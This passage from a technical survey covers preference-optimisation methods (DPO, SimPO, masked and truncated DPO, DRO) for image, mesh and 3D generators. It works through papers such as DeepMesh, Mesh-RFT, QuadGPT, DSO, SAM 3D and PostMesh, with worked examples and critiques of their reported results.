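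MaPO therefore seems to make SDXL's images more attractive, but to improve their match with general preferences less than Diffusion-DPO does. These comparisons use Pick-a-Pic training data, where mismatch is mild, so they don't contradict MaPO's advantage in teaching a new style.

Another way to handle a poor reference model is to keep updating it. *Bridging SFT and DPO for Diffusion Model Alignment with Self-Sampling Preference Optimization* (2024) uses earlier checkpoints of the model in training as references. These checkpoints also generate images to replace the losing ones, and the method estimates whether each generated image should count as a winner or a loser. It reached a PickScore of 21.57 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 without human-labelled pairs.

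### SimPO for images made of tokens

SimPO works almost unchanged on image generators that produce tokens, because their log-probabilities can be computed exactly. *OSPO* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Janus-Pro, an open model that reads and writes both text and images as tokens.

In their method, Janus-Pro makes its own preference pairs. It writes a prompt, then alters it by replacing, swapping or removing an object or attribute. It adds the same background detail to both prompts and generates the winning image from the original and the losing image from the altered version. It then answers yes-or-no questions about whether each image matches the original prompt. The team discarded pairs in which the winner scored too low or the loser passed every question, which left 20,000 examples for training.

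The loss keeps SimPO's length normalisation and target margin, with $\beta = 5$ and $\gamma = 2.5$, but gives double weight to tokens that depict objects from the prompt. The model's attention between words and image regions identifies these tokens. Since every image fills the same grid, dividing by the number of tokens only changes the scale here too.

Counting object tokens twice can introduce a new bias, because the loss divides by the number of tokens rather than their total weight. Suppose every token has a log-probability of −2, and objects cover 25% of the winner and 50% of the loser. The weighted averages are then −2.5 and −3.0. Multiplying their difference by 5 gives the target margin of 2.5, so the pair meets the target only because objects cover less of the winner.

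Oh and colleagues also add the average likelihood loss on the winner, with a weight of 2. They argue that rewards on separate tokens can't reliably enforce the shape and layout of a whole image, so training needs the complete winner as an anchor. Trained this way, both the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro outperformed models trained with other self-training methods on T2I-CompBench++, which tests whether images contain the right objects, attributes and positions. The gains were largest for attributes such as colour and shape. This comparison covers the whole procedure, including the new way of making pairs, so it doesn't show how much SimPO contributed.

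## DPO for mesh generators that work token by token

Some 3D generators produce a surface as a sequence of tokens, one face at a time, much as Janus-Pro produces an image. These generators give an exact log-probability for every output, so the language-model DPO loss works on them without denoising errors or other substitutes for that probability.

These generators produce meshes, which are surfaces made of flat polygons called faces, whose corners are called vertices. The faces are usually triangles or quadrilaterals (quads). Many other 3D generators first produce a field of values in space and then extract a mesh automatically. The extracted mesh follows the shape closely, but its many irregular triangles are hard for artists to edit or animate. A token-by-token generator can replace it with a cleaner mesh. The generator's prompt is a point cloud, a set of thousands of points sampled from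 the shape's surface.

### Writing a surface as a sequence

The token vocabulary is finite, so developers divide each axis into bins and replace every coordinate with its bin number. *QuadGPT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,024 bins for coordinates from −0.95 to 0.95. A coordinate of 0.38 lies 70% of the way along the axis and becomes token 716. Each vertex takes three tokens, so a triangle takes nine and a quad takes twelve. QuadGPT adds three padding tokens in front of every triangle so that both kinds of face have the same length.

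The faces of a mesh have no natural order, so developers sort them by position, which gives each mesh a single correct sequence. QuadGPT, for example, builds its meshes from bottom to top. The DPO loss then needs no change, with the point cloud as $x$ and the sequences of the preferred and rejected meshes as $y_w$ and $y_l$.

A mesh of 5,000 triangles takes 45,000 tokens when written face by face, partly because each vertex is repeated in every face that touches it. *DeepMesh* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) shortens the sequence by grouping neighbouring faces into patches. A fan of five triangles around one vertex would take 45 tokens if written face by face, but it has only seven different vertices, or 21 coordinates. DeepMesh also divides space into nested blocks and omits a block's number when the next vertex lies in the same block. Together these steps remove about 72% of the tokens.

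### Faults that next-token training misses

Ordinary training raises the probability of each correct token given the correct tokens before it. Liu and colleagues call this a local objective that cannot optimise global properties such as clean topology (how the mesh's faces connect).

A single wrong token can crack a mesh, but the model's uncertainty about that token barely affects the average loss. Two triangles share an edge only if both use exactly the same tokens for its two ends. If the model gives one of these tokens a probability of 50% instead of 99%, the finished mesh has about an even chance of a crack. The loss on that token rises by 0.68, but the average over 45,000 tokens rises by only 0.000015.

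Edge flow depends on even more tokens. Artists want quads to line up in continuous rows that follow the shape, so the surface bends cleanly in animation. A row can pass through dozens of faces far apart in the sequence, and no single token determines whether it continues.

A model that matched the distribution of good meshes perfectly would rarely leave a hole. Real models make mistakes and then have to continue from them, which they don't practice in training because the beginning of the sequence is always correct. The training data also contain faults. *Mesh-RFT* (2025) reports that after filtering had reduced 2 million meshes to 800,000, some still had poorly triangulated regions.

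### DeepMesh: distance first, then human judgement

To make preference pairs, Zhao and colleagues sampled two meshes from their pretrained model for each point cloud. They compared each mesh with the true shape using the Chamfer distance, the average distance from points on each surface to the nearest points on the other. If both meshes exceeded a threshold, they discarded the pair. If only one did, they preferred the other. If neither did, volunteers chose the more attractive mesh.

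This produced 5,000 pairs. Sampling was slow because the full-size model took at least ten minutes to generate a mesh with over 30,000 faces. The team therefore filtered the shapes in advance, leaving out those with fewer than 5,000 faces and those on which the model had a very high or very low loss.

The sequences were also too long to train on whole, so Zhao and colleagues cut them into windows of 9,000 tokens, or roughly 3,600 triangles after compression, and applied DPO to these windows. This saves memory, but each window takes the label of the whole mesh. If volunteers rejected a chair because of a hole in its back, training also lowers the probability of the legs in a window that contains only the legs.

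On 100 test shapes, DPO reduced the Chamfer distance from 0.1001 to 0.0884 and the Hausdorff distance (the largest distance from any point on one surface to the nearest point on the other) from 0.1861 to 0.1708. In a user study of four models, the version with DPO received 37% of the preferences and the version without it 34%. The paper describes a clear visual advantage, but a lead of three percentage points is small. The distances improved more convincingly, which is expected because distance decided many of the training labels.

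### Mesh-RFT: three automatic measures

*Mesh-RFT* replaces the volunteers with software. Its model generates eight meshes for each point cloud, which gives 28 possible pairs. One mesh beats another only if it is better on all three of these measures:

- **Boundary edge ratio:** the share of edges that touch only one face. A closed surface scores 0. If one triangle is missing from a cube made of 12 triangles, 3 of the 18 edges lie on the hole and the ratio is 0.17.
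- **Hausdorff distance:** measured here between the mesh and the input point cloud. It reacts strongly to a missing part, which an average distance can hide.
- **Topology score:** a measure of how well the triangles merge into regular quads, calculated after software has merged them.

The topology score combines four parts, each at most 1:

$$\text{TS} = 0.4\,s_{\text{quads}} + 0.2\,s_{\text{angles}} + 0.3\,s_{\text{sides}} + 0.1\,s_{\text{neighbours}}$$

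The first part is the share of faces that are quads after merging. The second measures how close the quads' angles are to 90°, the third how even their sides are, and the fourth how similar neighbouring quads are in shape. Values of 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 give a score of 0.77, which the paper would report as 77. The third part is lenient, with a rectangle four times as long as it is wide getting 0.81, because half of the value depends only on whether opposite sides match.

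Requiring a win on all three measures makes the labels stricter. If the measures were unrelated, only a quarter of the pairs would qualify. Automatic scoring also takes much less compute than generation. The team generated 80,000 candidate meshes in about two days on 64 GPUs, then scored them in under an hour on one machine.

### Applying the preference to good and bad regions

Ordinary DPO raises or lowers the probability of a mesh as a whole, even though a winning mesh can contain poor regions and a losing one can contain good regions. Mesh-RFT's masked DPO instead labels each triangle as good if it merges into a quad whose quality exceeds a threshold, and as bad otherwise. The mask $\phi_t$ is 1 for all nine tokens of a good triangle and 0 for those of a bad one.

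The loss then uses only the winner's good faces and the loser's bad faces:

$$L_{\text{masked}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \ell^w - \beta \ell^l\big)$$

$$\ell^w = \log \frac{\sum_t \phi_t\, \pi_\theta(y_{w,t})}{\sum_t \phi_t\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,t})}, \qquad \ell^l = \log \frac{\sum_t (1-\phi_t)\, \pi_\theta(y_{l,t})}{\sum_t (1-\phi_t)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t})}$$

Here $\pi(y_t)$ is the probability of one token given the point cloud and the earlier tokens. If a losing mesh has 5,000 faces and 3,500 of them are good, the loss acts directly on only the other 1,500.

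The printed formula also differs from DPO by adding token probabilities instead of their logarithms. Suppose three good tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 under the trained model and 0.4, 0.8 and 0.2 under the reference model. DPO's log-ratio is 0.45, but the masked version gives $\log(1.55/1.40) = 0.10$. A very unlikely token hardly affects the sum, even though it may be the one that opens a crack. The standard DPO derivation doesn't cover this loss, because that derivation assigns rewards to complete outputs.

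The mask also can't mark a hole, because it applies only to tokens the model generated, and missing faces have no tokens.

The paper tests the choice of labels and the mask separately on dense meshes from another generator. The first DPO version picks winners by Hausdorff distance alone, the second uses all three measures, and the third adds the mask.

| Training | Chamfer distance | Hausdorff distance | Topology score | Boundary edge ratio |
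|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.1588 | 0.3196 | 76.5 | 0.0033 |
| DPO, distance labels | 0.1455 | 0.2919 | 75.7 | 0.0028 |
| DPO, all three measures | 0.1348 | 0.2625 | 77.9 | 0.0023 |
| Masked DPO, all three measures | 0.1286 | 0.2411 | 79.4 | 0.0015 |

Training with DPO on distance labels made the meshes more accurate, but their topology score, which those labels did not measure, fell below its starting value. Better labels then added 2.2 points, and the mask added another 1.5.

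The abstract reports a 4.9% higher topology score and a 17.4% lower Hausdorff distance than "global DPO". That baseline was trained on distance labels, so these figures combine the effects of changing the labels and adding the mask. Compared with DPO on the same labels, the mask raised the score by 1.9% and lowered the distance by 8.2%. Three of the four measures in the table were also used to decide the training labels. The fourth, Chamfer distance, also improved, but it is closely related to the Hausdorff distance. Users preferred the masked version too, but their reported shares add up to 137%, so they are hard to interpret.

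### QuadGPT: rows of quads and truncated DPO

Mesh-RFT generates triangles and is scored on how well they would merge into quads. QuadGPT generates quads directly, so its preference labels can be based on the edge flow of the actual faces. To trace this flow, software starts at one edge of a quad, crosses to the opposite edge, and repeats this in each adjoining quad. The faces crossed form a ring if the path returns to its starting edge, or a line if it stops before then.

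A cube made of six quads has three rings of four faces each. Splitting one face into two triangles breaks two of the rings into lines of three faces, so a change to one face can damage edge flow around the whole object.

Liu and colleagues choose the mesh with longer rows and fewer fractures as the winner. Because the model builds each mesh from bottom to top, they can find fractures in an unfinished mesh by counting faces with open edges below the current height. They made about 2,000 preference pairs from 500 dense meshes.

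QuadGPT's truncated DPO applies the DPO loss to a window of 36,864 tokens (3,072 faces) from each mesh, starting at a random position. DeepMesh also trains on windows, but QuadGPT's measures can score partial meshes, so a preference label can describe the window instead of the whole object.

The table shows the effect on dense meshes. Experts ranked five versions of the model from 0 (worst) to 4 (best). The table omits one of these versions, which was trained without the triangle-based starting point.

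| Training | Chamfer distance | Hausdorff distance | Share of quads | Expert score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.065 | 0.167 | 72% | 1.3 |
| Standard DPO | 0.073 | 0.188 | 74% | 1.1 |
| Truncated DPO, fractures only | 0.061 | 0.156 | 78% | 3.3 |
| Truncated DPO, fractures and rows | 0.057 | 0.147 | 80% | 3.7 |

Standard DPO made the meshes less accurate, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of truncation. The standard version trained only on complete meshes with few faces, whereas the truncated versions could learn from complex ones. The difference may come mainly from the data, although truncation made those data practical to use. Most of the gain in expert score came from avoiding fractures, and the reward for rows added less.

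Liu and colleagues also applied their truncated training to a version of the model that generates triangles. Its Chamfer distance fell from 0.062 to 0.051, lower than QuadGPT's. Experts still preferred QuadGPT's meshes, because converting the triangles into quads broke the edge flow.

### Masks on compressed tokens

*Hunyuan3D Studio* (2025) describes a Tencent pipeline that turns an image or text description into a game asset. One module rebuilds dense shapes as clean meshes and is trained with Mesh-RFT's three measures and masked loss.

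Mesh-RFT and Hunyuan3D Studio differ mainly in their tokens. Mesh-RFT writes every triangle in full because one wrong token in a compressed sequence can damage several faces. Hunyuan3D Studio uses compressed patches to save time. Its mask therefore covers a whole patch, which counts as good only if every face in it passes a test and the average topology score is high enough. The mask is less precise than Mesh-RFT's because one bad face can make an otherwise good patch count as bad.

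The report on the pipeline shows more complete and better-connected meshes after this training, but only in pictures. It is evidence that a company has built masked DPO into a production system, but the pictures don't show how much the method helps there.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mesh-Pro*, argue that fixed pairs make DPO inefficient and limit how well it works on unfamiliar shapes. Their method samples new meshes throughout training, in groups of four by default, and learns from their ranking. Each mesh's weight is proportional to how far its reward exceeds the lowest in the group, so rewards of 10, 6, 4 and 2 give weights of 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 and 0. With two meshes, the weights are 1 and 0 and the loss equals the DPO loss. The method keeps DPO's reference model.

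Tencent's Hunyuan team took part in Mesh-RFT, QuadGPT, Hunyuan3D Studio and Mesh-Pro, so these projects' results do not independently confirm one another. DeepMesh comes from another group.

### Face count and length normalisation

Meshes for the same shape can differ greatly in length. Suppose the winner has 2,000 triangles (18,000 tokens) and the loser has 6,000 (54,000 tokens). If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.001, the totals rise by 18 and 54. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's implicit rewards are 1.8 and 5.4, and the pair gets a gradient weight of 0.97. If the longer mesh were the winner, the weight would be 0.03. The reference model removes the effect of length at the start of training, but small changes per token still add up over a long sequence.

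Length normalisation would give both meshes the same reward here, because their average change per token is the same. Fixed windows already remove much of the effect of length. If both windows contain 36,864 tokens, dividing by length only changes the scale of the reward. Normalisation would still matter for meshes that don't fill a window, and QuadGPT's training data include models with as few as 500 faces.

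SimPO's averaging makes the reward gap less sensitive to small faults, especially in large meshes. Suppose the losing mesh's only fault is a patch of 10 triangles, or 90 tokens, and training lowers the log-probability of each token by 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's reward gap grows by 9, whatever the size of the mesh. With $\beta = 2$, SimPO's grows by 0.01 for a mesh of 18,000 tokens and by 0.003 for one of 54,000.

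SimPO's target margin makes this worse. The settings that Meng and colleagues recommend typically require a difference of about 0.5 in average log-probability. In the larger mesh, that amounts to 27,000 in total, which is unlikely to come from the faulty patch alone, so training would also have to lower the probability of thousands of good faces. A loss that averages only over the faulty region might be more suitable. Mesh-RFT's printed formula already does something similar, since a ratio of two sums over the same tokens is also a ratio of their averages.

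Padding could also bias SimPO towards triangles in QuadGPT, a model meant to produce quads. The first padding token shows that a triangle will follow, so the next two padding tokens are almost certain and have log-probabilities near zero. They raise the triangle's average log-probability without making it a better face. DPO would subtract most of this effect through the reference model. These are predictions from the formulas, not experimental findings.

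Normalisation cannot remove a length bias in the labels. On a square panel, a 10-by-10 grid of quads has rows of 10 faces and a 20-by-20 grid has rows of 20, so QuadGPT's measure of row length favours the denser grid, although an artist may want the simpler one. Mesh-Pro's reward includes the square of the number of open lines, which would be 400 for the first grid and 1,600 for the second.

*Mesh-RFT* reports that the small public version of DeepMesh produces excessively dense meshes. That could reflect a similar bias, but DeepMesh's preference pairs also left out simple shapes, and nobody has separated the two possible causes. Liu and colleagues tried unsuccessfully to give QuadGPT a target number of polygons. This is a practical limitation because game developers often need to keep an object under a fixed number of polygons.

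### SimPO itself in 3D

No published 3D generator appears to have been trained with SimPO's own loss, though an obscure or unpublished example may exist. All the mesh generators in this section keep a reference model, as do other 3D systems that use standard DPO, such as *SAM 3D* (2025), which reconstructs objects from photographs.

The closest case is *DreamDPO* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2025), which describes its loss as a reformulation of SimPO. Like SimPO, the loss has no reference model, but it lacks SimPO's logistic function, length normalisation and target margin. The method also optimises a single 3D object instead of training a generator.

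SimPO could be tested on mesh tokens without any technical obstacle, and it could save more computation there than it does for text. With random windows, the context before a token changes from one training step to the next, so developers using DPO can't compute the reference model's values once and store them. They would have to fix the windows in advance or run the reference model at every step.

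Quality is a weaker reason to remove the reference model. In DeepMesh, Mesh-RFT and QuadGPT, both meshes in a pair come from the model that training starts from, so reference mismatch should be small. It could become large if developers used artist-made meshes as winners.

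## DPO for 3D diffusion and flow models

Many generators that turn a photo into a 3D object are diffusion or flow models. They generate a compressed code for a shape, which a decoder converts into a surface. Preference training therefore uses denoising or velocity errors, with almost the same loss as for images. The 3D projects differ mainly in whether their preference labels come from a physics simulator, human judges or automatic scores.

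### A simulator that tests which objects stand

A generated 3D object can match a photo closely and still fall over, for instance because one leg is slightly short. In *DSO*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) gave two leading generators images of objects that can stand, taken from the generators' own training data. About 30% of the objects generated by TRELLIS and 15% of those generated by Hunyuan3D 2.0 were unstable.

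Their method, direct simulation optimisation (DSO), trains TRELLIS, an open image-to-3D generator, on its own successes and failures:

1. Render six images of each of about 13,000 objects from Objaverse, a public collection of 3D models.
2. Have TRELLIS generate four objects from each image, or 312,000 in total.
3. Place each object upright on flat ground in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and let it settle.
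4. Count the object as stable if it ends up tilted by less than 20°.
5. Pair a stable object with an unstable one from the same image, and apply the DPO loss.

Only 72,000 of the 312,000 objects (23%) were stable. The team deliberately chose people, animals and everyday items, many of which have two legs or a tall, thin shape. An image gives no preference pair if its four objects all stand or all fall. If every object had the same 23% chance of standing, all four would fall for $0.77^4 = 35\%$ of the images. The real share is probably higher, because some images are harder than others.

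TRELLIS generates an object's coarse shape with one flow model and adds fine detail with a second. Whether the object balances depends mostly on its coarse shape, so Li and colleagues train only the first model, using LoRA on its linear layers.

### Why a pass-or-fail test suits a preference loss

Gradient training requires a signal showing which small changes would improve an output, and a pass-or-fail test doesn't provide one. If an object's centre of mass lies 1 cm outside the area its feet enclose, the object falls, and it still falls after a change that moves the centre 1 mm closer to that area. Two earlier methods, Atlas3D and PhysComp, instead use physical measures that vary smoothly, such as how far the object tips. But they need a differentiable simulator, which gradients can pass through, and such simulators are slower and less numerically stable.

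DPO only needs a label for which of two objects is better. Any simulator can supply that label, and it has to run only once per object, before training starts. Reinforcement learning could also use a pass-or-fail reward, but it would require decoding and simulating new objects throughout training. Li and colleagues rule this out as too computationally intensive, partly because extracting a mesh requires evaluating the shape at a dense grid of points.

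One drawback is that DPO can keep widening the reward gap long after the generator produces stable objects. It can do so because the labels are completely certain, as they are for language models when all judges agree.

### Direct reward optimisation

Li and colleagues also propose a loss that needs no pairs, direct reward optimisation (DRO). It starts from the same formula as DPO. Let $o$ be 1 if an object stands and 0 if it falls, and let $\ell$ be the log-ratio between the trained model and the reference model, averaged over the denoising chains that could have produced the object. For the best possible model,

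$$o(x_0) = \beta\, \ell(x_0) + \beta \log Z(I)$$

where $I$ is the input image. DPO subtracts this equation for one object from the same equation for another, which removes $Z$. DRO instead tries to satisfy it for each object separately, by minimising the difference between the two sides:

$$L = \big|\, o(x_0) - \beta\, \ell_\theta(x_0) - \beta \log Z(I) \,\big|$$

This still contains $Z$. To remove it, the team points out that the labels 0 and 1 are arbitrary. Any two numbers would do, as long as the one for stable objects is higher. If the two labels are far enough apart, the value on the right-hand side of the first equation stays between them throughout training. For a stable object, the difference is then the upper label minus this value. For an unstable one, it is this value minus the lower label. The absolute value is no longer necessary, and $Z$ and the labels become constants that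 don't affect the gradient. Apart from a constant factor, this leaves

$$L = \big(1 - 2\,o(x_0)\big)\, \ell_\theta(x_0)$$

which raises the log-ratio of stable objects and lowers that of unstable ones. The last step replaces the log-ratio with errors, as in Diffusion-DPO. The reference model's error is another constant, so it drops out too:

$$L_{\text{DRO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[w(t)\,\big(2\,o(x_0) - 1\big)\, e_\theta(x_0, t)\Big]$$

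Here $e_\theta$ is the trained model's squared error on a noisy version of the object, and $w(t)$ is a weight that depends on the noise level. DRO therefore lowers this error on stable objects, as ordinary training does, and raises it on unstable ones. It can use every object, including those from images that give no pairs, and it never runs the reference model.

However, moving the labels apart with $\beta$ unchanged gives stability more weight relative to the KL penalty, which is the same as lowering $\beta$. If $\beta$ rises in proportion to keep the same optimum, the log-ratio has no wider a range than before.

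Removing the absolute value also removes the point at which training should stop. Suppose that half of the objects the reference model generates for an image are stable, that $\beta = 0.1$, and that the labels are the original 0 and 1. Then $\log Z$ is 9.3. The original loss reaches zero at a log-ratio of 0.69 for a stable object, which makes it twice as probable as under the reference model, and at −9.3 for an unstable object. The simplified loss has no minimum at either point.

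### The term without a lower bound

DRO's loss is the denoising error for a stable object and minus that error for an unstable one. The error can't fall below zero, but it can grow without limit. Suppose a stable and an unstable object both have an error of 0.10, so their losses add up to 0. Denoising the stable object perfectly would lower the total to −0.10. Raising the unstable object's error to 10 would lower the total to −9.9, but would probably ruin the model.

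The gradient makes this worse because the error is a squared distance, so its gradient with respect to the prediction grows in proportion to the distance. At an error of 10, the distance is ten times as large as at an error of 0.10, so the push away from the unstable object is ten times as strong. DRO also lacks DPO's logistic weight, so it is the diffusion counterpart of unlikelihood training.

Li and colleagues don't list a cap on the loss. Training seems to stay stable because it changes the model little and ends early. They train only LoRA parameters in one of the two flow models, and the learning rate rises over the first 2,000 steps to a maximum of $5 \times 10^{-6}$. DRO training stops after 4,000 steps, compared with 8,000 for DPO. With 48 objects per step, DRO uses about 192,000 objects, less than one pass over the data.

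Stopping early may be especially important because the team samples uniformly from each image's objects. If the batches have the same mix as the dataset, 77% of their objects push errors up. The paper doesn't test which of these settings matters most, or how long DRO can run before it fails.

The paper reports that when DPO training runs too long, stability keeps improving while the shapes get much worse. Eventually the generator adds a flat base under objects, which keeps them from toppling. The base passes the simulator's test but doesn't appear in the input photo. The reference model did not prevent this. Training on a sixteenth of the dataset, about 19,000 objects, gave results similar to training on the full set, but training collapsed on extremely small sets.

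### Stability, accuracy and speed

The main test used 780 images of 65 objects held out of training. The first table includes supervised fine-tuning on the stable objects alone. The F-score is higher when more of the generated and true surfaces lie close to each other.

| Method | Stable | Average tilt | Chamfer distance | F-score | Time per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRELLIS | 85.1% | 14.1° | 0.0485 | 73.1 | 10 seconds |
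| Fine-tuning on stable objects | 89.5% | 10.2° | 0.0440 | 76.2 | 10 seconds |
| DPO | 95.1% | 5.4° | 0.0480 | 73.6 | 10 seconds |
| DRO | 99.0% | 1.9° | 0.0440 | 76.2 | 10 seconds |
| Atlas3D | 69.4% | 32.9° | – | – | 2 hours |

Atlas3D optimises each object separately. It works from text, so the team gave it captions instead of the images, which makes the comparison loose. PhysComp offers a closer comparison because it adjusts an object from TRELLIS until it balances. It was slow on the team's hardware, so they ran it only on the 11 objects for which TRELLIS had generated unstable results.

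| Method, 11 difficult objects | Stable, among finished outputs | Stable, among all runs | Chamfer distance | Time per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRELLIS | 54.5% | 54.5% | 0.0529 | 10 seconds |
| PhysComp | 80.3% | 37.1% | 0.0698 | 15 minutes, plus TRELLIS |
| DPO | 82.6% | 82.6% | 0.0509 | 10 seconds |
| DRO | 95.5% | 95.5% | 0.0520 | 10 seconds |

PhysComp produced an object in only 46% of its runs. If the other runs count as failures, using PhysComp gave worse results than leaving TRELLIS's objects unchanged. Each run had a 30-minute limit, whereas the PhysComp paper reported an average of 80 seconds, so different hardware may explain some of the failures.

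DPO and DRO made objects much more stable without making them less accurate. Accuracy and tilt also showed no significant correlation across 800 objects from the original TRELLIS, so a more stable shape doesn't have to be less accurate. DRO's gain in accuracy is harder to judge because the paper gives identical values for DRO and supervised fine-tuning on both geometric measures, which could be a copying error. The DRO values are probably right, because a second DRO model, trained on different data, scored almost the same (0.0455 and 76.1).

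That second model used no existing 3D objects. GPT-4 wrote 1,000 descriptions, the image generator FLUX turned them into pictures, and TRELLIS made 64,000 objects from those. After training on these objects, the DRO model produced stable outputs 97.6% of the time, and the DPO model did so 93.5% of the time.

Photographs of difficult objects remained a problem. Training with DSO raised the share of generated objects that were stable from 67.5% to 85.0% for alarm clocks, but only from 44.4% to 58.1% for motorcycles on kickstands.

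Li and colleagues suggest that DRO may be a better choice than DPO for aligning diffusion models in general. They offer only weak evidence for this, since they tuned neither method extensively and took DPO's $\beta$ of 500 from earlier work on video. A binary test is also the easiest case for DRO, because DRO needs a separate judgment of each output. Human preference data usually records only which of two outputs is better.

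### SAM 3D: people choose between meshes

Meta's SAM 3D reconstructs objects from ordinary photographs, where they may be small or partly hidden. Few people can build a 3D model of such an object, but most can say which of two models looks more like it. Meta's team based its data collection on this difference (*SAM 3D*).

Annotators without special training saw a photo and two candidate meshes. The meshes rotated automatically, and annotators could also turn them by hand. They chose the better one or called them equal. A new candidate then replaced the loser, or a random one of the two after a tie, until the annotator had seen all 6 to 10 candidates. The comparisons took 80 seconds in total on average, or roughly 9 to 16 seconds each. The annotator then rated the final winner. If it was good enough, it became an example for supervised fine-tuning, and the rejected candidates supplied losers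 for preference pairs.

At first, most candidates came from other generators and a library of existing meshes, because SAM 3D could not yet produce good ones. Later, its own outputs made up about 80% of the annotated data. For the preference stage, the team discarded losing candidates from other systems because SAM 3D was unlikely to generate anything like them.

Annotators made more than 7 million comparisons over the whole project, but the preference stage used only about 44,000 pairs for the shape model and about 73,000 for the texture model. It trained both models using the velocity-error form of DPO with a reference model. Training made only one pass over the shape model's pairs.

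The table shows how the shapes improved with each stage. The test compares reconstructions with 1,000 meshes that professional artists made from photographs. Its F-score uses a much stricter distance threshold than DSO's, so the two scores are not comparable.

| Training stage added | F-score | Volume overlap | Chamfer distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic objects, alone and pasted into photos | 0.171 | 0.168 | 0.0760 |
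| Fine-tuning on the annotators' winners | 0.203 | 0.203 | 0.0578 |
| DPO | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.0498 |
| Fine-tuning on artists' meshes | 0.233 | 0.234 | 0.0445 |
| DPO again | 0.234 | 0.231 | 0.0400 |

The first DPO stage reduced the Chamfer distance by 14% and the second by 10%. The second stage barely changed the F-score and slightly lowered the overlap, so it may have removed large errors, such as missing or stray parts, without making the surfaces more precise. This would fit the team's reason for using DPO, which was that people notice faults, such as broken symmetry or an open surface, that barely affect the ordinary flow loss. For texture, annotators preferred the version with DPO to the previous version in 66.4% of comparisons.

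These figures don't separate the effect of the preference loss from that of longer training. Another table in the paper is meant to show the final model without the first DPO stage, but its numbers are the same as those of the model that had just completed that stage, so it can't show what the stage contributed.

The team also used DPO to find training data. For difficult photos, none of the usual candidates was good enough, so the team generated 50 candidates for each, ranked them in a knockout tournament and showed the winner to annotators. The tournaments used two judges, a vision-language model and the implicit reward of a DPO-trained model. This recovered an acceptable mesh for 86.8% of objects that previously had none, and about 80% of the recovered data came from the implicit reward. Fine-tuning on these meshes lowered the Chamfer distance on a set of rare, difficult objects from 0.0059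 to 0.0053.

### PostMesh: labels from the generator's own samples

*PostMesh* (Kwon, 2026) applies preference training to the kind of clean, editable mesh that token-by-token generators also produce. Its base model, MeshFlow, is a flow model that generates one code per vertex, all at once, and a decoder turns the codes into vertices and faces. MeshFlow takes about 2 seconds per mesh, but its meshes contain long, thin triangles and loose fragments. These faults appear only after decoding, so the flow loss doesn't measure them, and no gradient passes back through the decoder. The setup is similar to DSO's, but a program that inspects meshes replaces the simulator.

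The model generates 16 meshes for each input shape. Part of each mesh's score comes from comparing its outline and depth with the input's from eight viewpoints. The rest depends on properties of the mesh itself, including the length of its rows of quads, Mesh-RFT's topology score, thin triangles, fragments and the number of faces. Neither the training nor the scoring uses artist-made meshes.

The method first rejects any mesh that is much worse than the rest of its group on a basic measure, such as distance from the input or number of fragments. The best remaining mesh becomes the winner. The losers are the rejected meshes and any others that score clearly below the winner. The method then drops pairs in which the winner matches the input less well than the loser.

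Each winner can have several losers, and the loss is a weighted average over them:

$$L = \frac{\sum_j \omega_j \left[-\log \sigma\!\left(-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\, d_j\right)\right]}{\sum_j \omega_j} + \gamma\, e^w_\theta, \qquad d_j = (e^w_\theta - e^w_{\text{ref}}) - (e^{l_j}_\theta - e^{l_j}_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight of a winner-likelihood term, not SimPO's target margin. A rejected mesh has a weight $\omega$ of 1. Each other loser's weight is its score gap to the winner divided by the largest such gap in the group. If the winner scores 0.80 and two losers score 0.70 and 0.60, their weights are 0.5 and 1. The winner and its losers also receive the same random noise, so differences between their errors come from the meshes, not the noise.

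Kwon trained one model without the winner-likelihood term and could not establish whether the term helps. Its weight may have been too small to tell. With $\beta = 2{,}000$, the preference part initially multiplies the gradient of the winner's error by $1{,}000 \times 0.5 = 500$, while the winner-likelihood term multiplies it by 1. The term can make a clear difference only if the winner's and losers' gradients almost cancel, or after the reward gap has grown to about 7. A larger $\gamma$ would test the term better.

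Training took two rounds of 1,000 updates each and about 10 hours on a single GPU. The table compares the resulting model with the base model and with Mesh Silksong, a strong token-by-token generator, on 300 new objects.

| Model | Topology score | Quads in rows | Defective surface | Chamfer distance (×100) | Time per mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeshFlow | 0.575 | 46.6% | 20.6% | 2.76 | 2.2 seconds |
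| PostMesh | 0.706 | 80.4% | 12.1% | 2.70 | 2.5 seconds |
| Mesh Silksong | 0.708 | 79.0% | 9.0% | 2.98 | 472 seconds |

The first two measures are part of the score used in training, and the third overlaps with it. But PostMesh also improved on properties that the score doesn't include. The share of edges that join more than two faces, which many editing programs can't handle, fell from 11.0% to 4.8%. The output still had at least five more small pieces than an artist's mesh in 65% of cases, compared with 74% for MeshFlow.

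Fine-tuning on the winners alone was less effective than the full method. In a separate test on 200 objects, it put 54% of quads in rows instead of 75%, and left about 20% of the surface defective instead of 11%. The losers therefore added useful information, as they did in DSO.

Kwon considered a study with artists too costly and did not run one. Instead, Claude Opus 5.5, a vision-language model, judged 60 pairs of meshes without knowing which method had made them. It preferred PostMesh to MeshFlow in 80% of comparisons and to Mesh Silksong in 62.5%. With only 60 objects, the 62.5% figure has a standard error of up to 6 points, so the lead over Mesh Silksong is uncertain.

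### Physics, human taste and automatic scores

The simulator measures one property, which is close to what DSO's users want, and gives the same result every time. But it assumes that objects are rigid and have uniform density, which is reasonable for many solid 3D prints and less so for a clock with a heavy battery. It also ignores appearance, so a generator can pass the test by giving an object a flat base.

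Human annotators can catch faults that nobody thought to write a check for, but their judgements vary more. In the SAM 3D project, two annotators agreed on fewer than 75% of comparisons. If annotators sided with the majority view independently and with the same probability, 75% agreement would mean that each did so about 85% of the time. Since actual agreement was lower, at least one label in seven would go against the majority. The team attributes most of the disagreement to candidates that were similar or had different strengths. The vision-language model agreed with people 69% of the time and DPO's implicit reward about 65%, not far below the rate at which people agreed with each other.

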